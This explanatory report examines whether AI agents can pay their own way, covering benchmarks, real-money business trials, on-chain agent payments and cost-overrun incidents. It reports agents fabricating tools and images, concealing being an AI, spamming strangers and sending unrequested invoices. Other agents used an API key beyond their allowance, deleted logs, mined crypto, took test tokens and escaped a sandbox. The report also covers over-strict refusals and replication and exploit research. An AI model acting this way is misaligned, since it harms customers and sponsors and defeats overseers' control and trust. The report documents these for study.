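United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that an agent called Manus led the first results with 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.1% and GPT-5 with 1.7%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

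Part of this rise came from better equipment. The newer agents had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and, where a task needed it, an A100 chip. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. A self-funding agent could use the same setup but would have to pay for it.

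The Center capped spending at $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. These caps allow a rough check of whether the agents could break even, assuming that a client pays the full price for acceptable work and nothing otherwise. The average project was worth $600, three times the median, because a few were very expensive.

| Agent | Automation rate | Spending cap per project | Average income per attempt, at $600 a project | At $200 a project |
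| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $95 | $32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | $17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $38 | $13 |

If the agents spent up to their caps, only Opus 4.8 would break even, and only at the higher price. The Center set the caps so that not too many projects would reach them, so the true costs were lower and Fable 5 might have come close to covering them. But the $600 column probably overstates earnings, because it assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. An agent that took every job on the list in mid-2026 would most likely have lost money or made very little, despite respectable revenue.

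### Choosing the right jobs

The cost wall would lead an agent that can choose its jobs to take short ones, but in the Remote Labor Index, agents succeed as often, or slightly more often, on jobs that took professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons don't fit this kind of work.

The type of job matters much more. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. So the cost wall applies to software and similar work, not to freelancing in general. An agent could improve its margin considerably by specialising in jobs that take people a long time but are easy for it. If Fable 5 could have selected in advance the 38 projects it would complete, and if those were worth close to the average, it could have spent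 its full $150 on each and made a large profit.

Agents are poor at telling whether their work is good enough, even after they have finished it. The Center built an AI agent to open each piece of work and judge whether a client would accept it. This judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.3%. Even if the judge passed every GPT-5.5 project that the humans approved, at least 65% of the ones it passed were not good enough. An agent that relied on such a judge would therefore send clients a lot of bad work. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was crude. A judge could discover this only by opening the model file in the right software.

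An agent's skill at freelance work is also a surprisingly poor predictor of how well it can run a business. Fable 5 ranked ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index but came last when the same three models competed in Vending-Bench Arena. Producing a good floor plan and getting a wholesaler to lower a price are different skills, and a self-funding agent would need some of both.

### Trading, flawed contracts and getting resources

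Trading appeals to people who want an agent to support itself, because it needs no clients. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested trading strategies based on language models against about two decades of prices for more than 100 stocks, with commissions deducted. Most of the advantage over the market reported in earlier work, which usually covered short periods and a handful of stocks, disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when prices rose, so they fell behind an investor who held the shares, and they took heavy losses when prices fell. These results are more discouraging because the models' training data may have included how those companies fared, which could have helped them. The models are now well out of date, and newer ones might do better.

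In a December 2025 study, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could steal money by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Working only in simulation, the agents found ways to take $4.6 million from contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. The amount agents could take in simulation had roughly doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year.

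Those contracts were already known to be flawed. When the agents searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, they found flaws worth $3,694. The search with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of $218 in late 2025. Inference has since become cheaper for a given level of ability. But the doubling time is a poor guide to future income, because contract owners can run the same search before they publish and each flaw pays only once.

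The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the skills an agent would need to spread without permission, in four areas that include obtaining resources such as money and compute. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families across all four areas, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds just 7% of the time would meet it if attempts are independent. Such a low success rate would be expensive for an agent that pays for its own failures. In a later report, the institute gave a success rate of about 60% on its replication tests for the best models of 2025, up from about 5% in 2023.

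### Customers who are already there

None of these tests requires the agent to find customers. A vending machine on a San Francisco street has passers-by whether or not the agent tries to attract them. In the Remote Labor Index, a client has already decided to buy, written a brief and settled on a price. A real freelancer has to find that client, win the job against other bidders, ask about whatever the brief leaves out and adapt when the client changes their mind. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about the index and two comparable tests. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too neat and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

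The simulated people are also easier to deal with in some ways. The supplier that matched Opus 5.5's invented soda price did not ask to see an invoice, as a real supplier might have. Customers in the vending simulation respond to price and weather by a fixed rule, and they do not tell others when they are refused a refund. Vending-Bench 2 corrects for part of this by including suppliers that cheat, which may even make dealing with suppliers harder than it usually is.

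Tests on real work inside an organisation give some idea of how much neatly defined tasks overstate agents' abilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI needed done. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Those tasks still came from an employer that knew what it wanted. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Andon Labs let agents think up their own businesses and sell to the public, all 15 businesses lost money.

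## Trials in which agents ran businesses with real money

Since 2025, Anthropic, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs have given agents real money and let them sell to real customers. Every agent had a sponsor, and nearly all the businesses lost money. The main exception is the second phase of Anthropic's Project Vend, in which people did much of the work.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius spent about a month running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. It was also the wholesaler, though nobody told Claudius this.

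Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers but that the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Its largest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

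For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave it a web browser, software for tracking customers and orders, a record of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. They also told it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent sold custom T-shirts and other merchandise, and a third, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London.

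These changes worked fairly well. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated" as the phase went on, and ranks the checking procedures among the most useful changes. The chief executive was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

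People still delivered goods, stacked shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that American law forbids such contracts. Claudius had no way to pay for stock, a restriction meant to make it check with a human before every purchase. Its customers had also grown tired of pressing it for discounts, which probably helped its margins.

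The business was also small. One message from Seymour Cash listed the quarter's revenue so far as $2,649, against a target of $15,000. Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit figures include the cost of inference, which could easily matter at that scale. So the second phase is good evidence that an agent with human help can run a simple shop at a profit, but much weaker evidence that the agent could cover the cost of its own inference.

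Andon Labs' other vending machines did worse at first. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of just over $14,000. None of the agents had made a "meaningful profit" despite regular help from staff, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

The company has since become much more positive. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that the machine at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and he doubted that humans could do much better. His remarks fit the improvement Anthropic described, but *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which reports them, includes no financial accounts to support them.

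### A shop and a café

Andon Labs then tried businesses with rent and staff. Its founders leased a store in San Francisco for $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (The Star, *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, 2026). Luna found contractors, chose products, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. The store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

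Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The store lost money instead. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, an early report, put the losses at about $13,000. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of tokens, according to an SFGATE article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

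The actual losses may be even larger. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. If the rent came out of Luna's budget, only $2,500 of the $40,000 fall is left to account for all the other costs that sales did not cover, including stock, wages and tokens. Andon Labs was therefore probably paying some of the store's costs separately.

It is also unclear how much of the store Luna runs. A clerk named Felix told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

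An agent named Mona ran Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. Two weeks after the café opened, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a very favourable account of it, but Mona was already making poor purchases. Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. On those days the café would have made no profit even with free rent, staff and coffee.

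Early sales at AI-run businesses are a poor guide to later sales because many customers come to see the AI. *On Running a Real Business*, an essay Luna wrote 13 days after Andon Market opened, acknowledges this and adds that curiosity won't bring in enough money to cover a three-year lease.

### Bottleneck Labs' two trials

Bottleneck Labs' trials were shorter and gave the agents more freedom. In the first, Saul, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent that struggled to pay a user-testing service, had to grow its iPhone app, GutCheck, which already had 61 users. The prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

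Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* praises Saul's work on the code. But Saul spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach customers. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. The founder of a patient support group let it advertise on the group's forum, but a bot check blocked it, so Saul asked him to post the ad himself, and he agreed. Saul also lost three hours when Chrome used up the computer's memory, a problem it never noticed.

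As the deadline approached, Saul tried to improve its numbers with a $99.50 campaign that rewarded 50 testers for paying for the app. It also sent a lot of unwanted email to people who had tested the app, changed the price six times in 12 hours, and finally made the app free. It ended with 66 users.

The second trial gave seven models 72 hours, a Mac mini and $300 each, along with tools for email, web browsing and taking payments. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together, the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. They had no customers, and the only payment was $5 that the Grok agent paid itself.

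The Qwen 3.8 agent set up a service that checks public software projects for faults. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until its email provider limited it, then bought a subscription to another provider, which blocked it after 113 messages. It then used Stripe, which automatically emails invoices to customers, to send 50 invoices for between $49 and $599 each to people who had ordered nothing. The agent considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action".

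The Grok 4.5 agent offered to rewrite CVs. It collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News, a technology forum, and emailed them repeatedly. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. When the agent reached its email limit, it also sent invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all their invoices, which totalled $12,350 from Qwen and $81 from Grok.

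The reported losses are larger than the fall in the agents' balances because they include inference:

| | First trial | Second trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents and time | 1 for 24 hours | 7 for up to 72 hours |
| Starting balance | $350.00 | $2,100.00 |
| Closing balance | $250.50 | $1,740.20 |
| Fall in balance | $99.50 | $359.80 |
| Inference | $347.50 (inferred) | About $2,800 |
| Reported loss | $447 | Nearly $3,200 |
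| Revenue from customers | $0 new | $0 |

The inference figure for the first trial is what remains of the $447 after accounting for the balances. It equals about $1.08 per million prompt tokens, which is plausible for an agent that mostly re-reads its own history. If the figure is right, inference made up more than three quarters of the loss in both trials.

### Fifteen businesses run by newer models

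Andon Labs gave newer models a more generous test at the end of November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 and a bank account per business, and had 77 hours. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers could not get simply by asking a chatbot. The table combines each business's sales and losses from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* with the revenue that Faisal reports.

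| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130, $311 |

These losses exclude the cost of inference. Astra came first because it spent very little, including $65 per business on advertising. It also read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to buy. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, but attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

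Fable's results are more encouraging than its second place suggests. It sold reports for building permits and same-day funeral programmes, among other things, and found all its customers through Google Ads. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 to earn $698. If 4% of the same visitors had bought, revenue would have been about $1,640, which is close to break-even before inference. (This assumes that serving the extra customers would have cost nothing.)

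*did you make it ok* (Warner, 2026), a marketing newsletter promoting an interview, reports much greater success by a man whose agents had built 1,682 companies with a combined annualised revenue of $1.6 million. That averages only about $80 a month per company before expenses, whereas each agent in Bottleneck Labs' second trial used about $400 of inference in three days. The claim is therefore weak evidence that such companies cover the cost of their own agents.

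### Why the businesses failed

Finding customers was the hardest part. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial drew only 11 visitors between them. If 4% of those visitors had bought something, the agents would have made less than half a sale in total, so their lack of revenue is very weak evidence of the quality of what they were selling. Claudius never had this problem, because its customers worked in the same building as the fridge. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't have it either in the simulated vending business, where Andon Labs reports an average closing balance of $9,619.

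Agents also wasted a lot of time. Almost every agent in Bottleneck Labs' second trial chose to sleep for most of it, and the one running on Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. Sleeping is a sensible way to save on inference while waiting for replies, but it doesn't help an agent with no customers. Claudius and Seymour Cash wasted time in conversation, occasionally spending all night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their prompts.

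People easily persuaded the vending agents to give up money and goods. One of Andon Labs' agents sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters took over a version of Claudius, they persuaded it to give away its entire stock. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them behave like a friend rather than a shopkeeper.

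These customers were unusually hostile, since many were trying to trick the agent for fun. Newer agents may also be harder to fool. In 2026 an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, which was buying supplies for a *Fortune* conference, rejected a forged letter that named senior staff. It was worse at handling dozens of requests at once. According to Lichtenberg, it recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

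Some of the deception came from the same tendency to please. An agent running on GPT-5 told Andon Labs staff that it had a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart. It had no such tool, but when questioned it made up a name and a list of settings for one. In other cases, deception served the business. Luna did not tell some job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that disclosing this would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Qwen's invoices are another example of deception that served the business, and they are more worrying because the recipients had never dealt with the agent.

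### Prompts, time and luck

The prompts probably explain part of the bad behaviour. Bottleneck Labs gave its agents unrestricted computers and told them to make as much money as possible right away. Andon Labs prohibited unsolicited messages, the most obvious form of misconduct.

But models behaved differently under the same instructions. In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 sales messages, got no reply and tried another approach, while Grok went on to email hundreds of job seekers. In Andon Labs' test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, but Fable refused because it would be a false statement about identity.

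The short trials were a harsh test of profit, since few new businesses make money in their first three days. A deadline may also encourage desperate measures, such as Saul's price cuts. But the shop and the café were still losing money after five months or more, though they also had to pay wages and rent, which an online business could avoid.

Newer models have not solved the problem so far. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Bottleneck Labs' agents, but they had more than three times as much money per business and could buy advertising more easily, so the models may explain only part of the difference. Project Vend and Andon Market, which ran for months, started with much older models.

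The samples are also too small to rank the models with confidence. One business, which sold funeral programmes, caused half of Fable's total loss. Without it, Fable's average loss would have been $128 instead of $203.

These trials also can't rule out an occasional success. Bottleneck Labs' eight runs and Andon Labs' 15 businesses were all short, and none of the 23 made a profit. If each had an independent 12% chance of making one, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all 23 failed. A sponsor, or an agent with savings, could therefore start many businesses and keep the few that worked. But Andon Labs' 15 businesses lost an average of $183 each before inference costs. At that average loss and a 12% success rate, each successful business would have to earn about $1,340 to cover the failures.

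## What deployed agents do with wallets and cloud accounts

The trials of AI-run businesses covered a few dozen agents, and the companies that ran the trials chose what to publish. Public blockchains contain records of far more agents, and researchers can use these records to count payments and follow money from wallet to wallet. But a blockchain doesn't record whether a person or an agent sent a payment, or what the payment was for.

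### Registered agents and their wallets

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of agents with crypto wallets. It starts with ERC-8004, a standard for public registries where anyone can list an agent with its services, wallet and user reviews. On August 3, 2026, these registries listed 386,665 agents on 26 blockchain networks.

Many of those agents probably do nothing. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found a large share of inactive "zombie" agents and evidence that people had registered agents in batches. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* found that a few wallets owned a large share of the agents and accounted for many of the reviews.

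Jin and colleagues therefore looked more closely at the 20,922 agents (5% of the total) that list a service using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They randomly sampled these agents on each of three networks and traced the sampled agents to 605 wallets. They counted a wallet as active if it had sent at least one successful transaction between January 1 and August 1.

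| Network | Registered agents | Reviews per agent | Agents listing a tool service | Sampled wallets that were active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BNB Smart Chain | 238,206 | 0.05 | 1.5% | 91% |
| Base | 40,591 | 10.3 | 10.8% | 85% |
| Celo | 9,701 | 2.8 | 88.4% | 40% |

Of the 605 wallets, 445 (74%) were active, but that required only one transaction in seven months. The active wallets averaged slightly less than one transaction a day, and 76 wallets on Celo sent 43% of all the transactions. The 74% figure is weak evidence of how active agents are across the registries, because the sample left out the 95% of agents that list no tool service.

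Jin and colleagues could not classify 52% of the transactions. Of the rest, 68% moved tokens or gave another program permission to move them, and 31% were trades on decentralised exchanges. Some of the transfers may have paid for compute, but the blockchain shows only the amount and the two addresses.

People rather than agents may also have sent many of these transactions. When an agent had no wallet of its own on record, the researchers used its owner's address, which could be a person's ordinary wallet. They acknowledge that a transaction from a linked wallet does not prove that an agent initiated it.

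### How much of the payment traffic is real

Payments made through the x402 protocol should give a clearer picture of what agents buy. In the 30 days before their August cutoff, Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on the Base network. These totaled $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents each, and went from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. The average seller received $7.58, which would pay for less than eight hours of a model that costs a dollar an hour to run.

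Even these figures probably exaggerate the real trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They point out that the number of payments is very easy to inflate. The facilitator covers the network fee, so people can pay themselves millions of times at almost no cost. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000.

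Investigators usually spot fake trading by looking for rapid, regular payments of identical size, but a real agent buying data at a tenth of a cent per request would produce the same pattern. So Ling and colleagues grouped wallets that appeared to be linked, for example because the same source had funded them, and checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the group.

| Type of payment | What the researchers found | Share of payments |
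| --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious | The payer and recipient are the same wallet, or the money only circulates within a closed group | 21% |
| Internal | The payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but the group is not fully closed | 64% |
| Unattributed | The money reaches a wallet outside any group the researchers could link to the payer | 15% |

Internal payments are not evidence of independent customers, but they are not necessarily fraudulent. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents might fund them all from one account, and its bookkeeping would look much the same.

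The fictitious payments were larger than average and made up 54% of the money. That leaves at most $20.3 million of genuine trade, a generous limit because it still includes the internal payments. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. If agents had spent the smaller amount entirely on compute at $2.88 per GPU-hour, it would have kept about 10 H100 chips running over the period; the larger amount would have kept about 1,050 running. Payments on Solana, another network, add at most $9 million before any such checks.

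Some of the activity is testing. In June 2026, Coinbase's public catalogue of services that accept x402 listed 25,163 that could be paid on Base. Together, these listings used only 811 distinct recipient addresses. Of those, 624 had received at least one payment, which could have been a test, and 249 had earned at least $10. Median lifetime revenue among the 624 was $3.96. Two websites had produced 77% of the listings from templates and earned roughly $2,234 between them. Only 52% of the 910 web hosts behind the listings still responded with a request for payment when the researchers contacted them.

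It is harder to say how much of the activity is speculation. Ling and colleagues attribute the largest swings in traffic to campaigns by a few operators, and note that rewards linked to transactions encourage people to inflate the numbers. Activity was highly concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one party has everything, was above 0.98 for payers, recipients and value.

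The newer data show little sign of growth. Payments on Base averaged about $158,000 a day in the period Ling and colleagues studied, but about $21,000 a day in the month before August 3. The number of payments fell much less, from about 488,000 a day to 388,000. Part of the drop may come from different methods, since Jin and colleagues tracked 105 facilitator addresses and Ling and colleagues tracked 129. These figures exclude card payments and ordinary cloud bills, which may well be where agents spend most of their money.

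### Security problems in wallet software

Jin and colleagues also identified 377 relevant problem reports from 75 public software projects for agents that use blockchains. The largest category, with 118 reports (31%), was missing security controls. One tool let an agent run any command on its computer. Another wrote passwords for outside services into its logs, so anyone who could read the logs could use the passwords. An attacker who finds such a weakness may be able to spend the agent's money.

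These reports describe missing protections, not thefts, so we can't use them to estimate how much money agents have lost. Two language models sorted the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on security but very poorly on failures in communicating with a blockchain, where one counted 19 cases and the other 113.

Developers gave a substantive response to 55 of the 117 security reports that the researchers could follow up. Common repairs included keeping the signing key in a separate program and asking a person to confirm sensitive actions. Payment failures were rarer, and developers gave a substantive response to only one of nine reports about them. In one project, an agent could deliver finished work even though the customer's payment had failed. A fault like that could easily bankrupt an agent that depends on small fees. The developers fixed it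 by taking payment before starting work.

### An agent said to pay its own bills

EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* describes Sovra, a cartoonist agent that EigenCloud built and says "sustains itself financially". According to the company, Sovra reinvests its revenue without human intervention. It runs in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer designed to keep its contents secret even from the machine's operator.

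If the claim is true, Sovra is a self-funding agent. But EigenCloud gives no figures for Sovra's earnings, running costs or starting funds, so it is impossible to tell whether customers or EigenCloud cover its costs. EigenCloud also has an interest in the answer, because it builds infrastructure for such agents.

EigenCloud's phrase "growing its own funds" could describe customer payments, but a wallet also grows when its builder tops it up, when investors buy tokens or when the coins in it rise in price. Only customer payments would count as earnings from cartoons. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know where each deposit came from and what the agent's inference and hosting cost over the same period. Ling and colleagues' approach would help with this. If the "customers" had received their money from EigenCloud, then EigenCloud would still be the sponsor.

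The enclave may stop people from copying the key to Sovra's wallet, but whoever runs the computer can still turn it off.

### A $6,531 bill for a small scanning job

In most of the documented incidents, an agent working for a sponsor spent far more than the sponsor expected.

One of these began on DN42, a hobby network where people practise running the technology behind the internet. On May 9, 2026, an agent using the name JertLinc3522 asked the network's administrators for help. It said that its user wanted it to join DN42 and build an index of the network, and that its Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key would expire the following week. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a member's first-hand account.

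*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that planned to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. It rented five AWS servers, each with 48 virtual processors. According to Cross, a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Most of the bill came from repeated attempts at a failed set-up, each of which created another set of servers and supporting equipment.

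The operator noticed the charges after about a day and shut the agent down. AWS billed $6,531.30 and later reduced this to $1,894. The agent had rented the first servers for its task, though it badly overestimated what it needed, and it rented the duplicates by mistake. Nothing in either account suggests that it acquired the servers for any purpose other than the task.

Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so details that appear only in Cross's article may also be wrong. One DN42 member thought the first message didn't sound like it came from an agent and suspected a scam.

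Bills like this can grow quickly because cloud companies are slow to report spending. Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, puts the delay at roughly a day. That delay was acceptable when a person had to set up each server, but an agent can set up dozens before the first charge appears.

### The 826 child tasks

The largest reported bill for an individual user came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On July 10, 2026, a user asked it to check the interface of one part of a product. Codex started 826 child tasks, each with its own agent, and began working on server software, login systems, security audits and releases. It also switched from GPT-5.5 to the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*). No spending limit or alert stopped it. The user made the incident public on September 26.

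The $78,000 is an estimate of what the tokens cost, and it is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Cross reports that one group of 104 child tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens. At the $1.08 per million prompt tokens inferred for Saul, which ran on the same model, this group alone would have cost about $160,000. The counters may have included some tokens more than once, or more of the tokens may have been cheaper cached ones. The true cost could be very different from $78,000.

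Two features of Codex might help explain the July incident. In *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, Vaughan (2026) describes an optional mode in which the model can start other agents without the user asking, and attributes another surge in token use to it. Vaughan's *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* reports that agents started by GPT-5.6 Sol at its Ultra setting all ran at the full Ultra price, even when the user expected cheaper models. Neither article establishes that these features caused the July incident.

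The model may also have contributed. OpenAI found in its safety tests that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended in coding tasks. But that doesn't explain how the incident started, because the first agent ran on GPT-5.5.

Cross attributes the incident to a failure to limit the scope of the task in an early test version of Codex. On that reading, the agent used the extra compute for a task it had grossly misunderstood. It also deleted most of its logs, which is more troubling. The deletion might have been routine tidying or an attempt to hide what it had done, and the deleted logs could have shown which.

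Large companies have similar problems. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a coding job for Claude that failed and went 860% over budget, which implies an original budget of about $190,000. Nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). Overspending is hard to spot where heavy spending is normal. Cross reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers were using more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, a rate at which $78,000 lasts 11 days.

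### Taking resources to finish a task

In a few cases, an agent went beyond overspending and found a resource that its sponsor had not meant it to use. One Codex user described this in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum. When the agent reached the usage limit of the user's fixed-price subscription, it wrote a program that found the user's key for OpenAI's pay-as-you-go service. It then used that service to keep working, and spent $453 in a day.

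The user found out from the billing page. Codex's log of its requests showed nothing unusual, because the paid calls came from a separate script that the agent had run. The agent was clearly seeking a resource as a means to its task, since the limit would otherwise have stopped the work. It is less clear that the agent knew it was doing something wrong, because the key was in a file it could read, and developers often leave keys there for their programs to use.

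In October 2026, an OpenAI research agent took test Ethereum it had not been given so that it could finish a coding task, according to *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026). Test Ethereum is a practice currency for trying out software and isn't meant to have any cash value, so the financial harm was probably negligible. It is uncertain whether the agent would have done the same with real money, since it may have treated the test tokens as harmless.

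According to Alibaba's technical report on ROME, a model its researchers were training to work as an agent, the company's firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with the training records and concluded that the agent had caused the traffic. Without being instructed to do either, it had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted GPUs from training to mining.

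The researchers called this an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. But mining coins doesn't obviously help an agent with the tasks it was being trained on, so this case is weaker evidence than the subscription case that agents take resources to complete an assigned task. The mining doesn't look like a simple mistake either, because it takes several deliberate steps.

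A much larger incident in 2026 shows that an agent can escape its sponsor's control without seeking resources of its own. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dean Ball writes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the agents did not copy their own weights or try to obtain replacement compute. They kept running on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense, and OpenAI could have shut them down.

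### How often agents overspend

These incidents show what can happen, but they are almost useless for estimating how often it does. People write about a $6,531 bill for a hobby project because it is unusual and funny. They rarely write about an agent that stayed within its budget, and a company that loses money this way may prefer not to disclose it.

Larger collections have the same problem. Vaughan describes a catalogue of 63 overspending incidents from 2023 to 2026, each with a public problem report, a statement from a user or developer, and a documented loss in dollars. The catalogue helps identify common causes, such as an agent repeating a failed action indefinitely, much as the DN42 agent did, or a group of sub-agents each spending their parent's entire budget. But by design it excludes incidents without a documented loss, and it doesn't count agents that caused no trouble.

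Calculating an incident rate requires a count of how many times people used agents, and that number has been rising quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Each week, more than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point. The number of incidents could therefore have grown fivefold without any agent becoming less reliable. At a million runs a day, a fault that affected one run in a million would cause about 365 incidents a year.

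Company surveys could help, but they often define an incident very broadly. Cross cites an April 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that most companies running agents had at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. More than a third of these incidents caused a direct financial loss. That suggests the published cases are only a small part of the total. But the report doesn't give a rate per task, and a company with thousands of agents would probably have at least one incident even if each agent were very reliable.

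Some apparent overspending by agents may be overbilling by the provider. According to Cross, OpenAI began investigating overbilling in its service for developers who build agents in September 2026 and later promised refunds.
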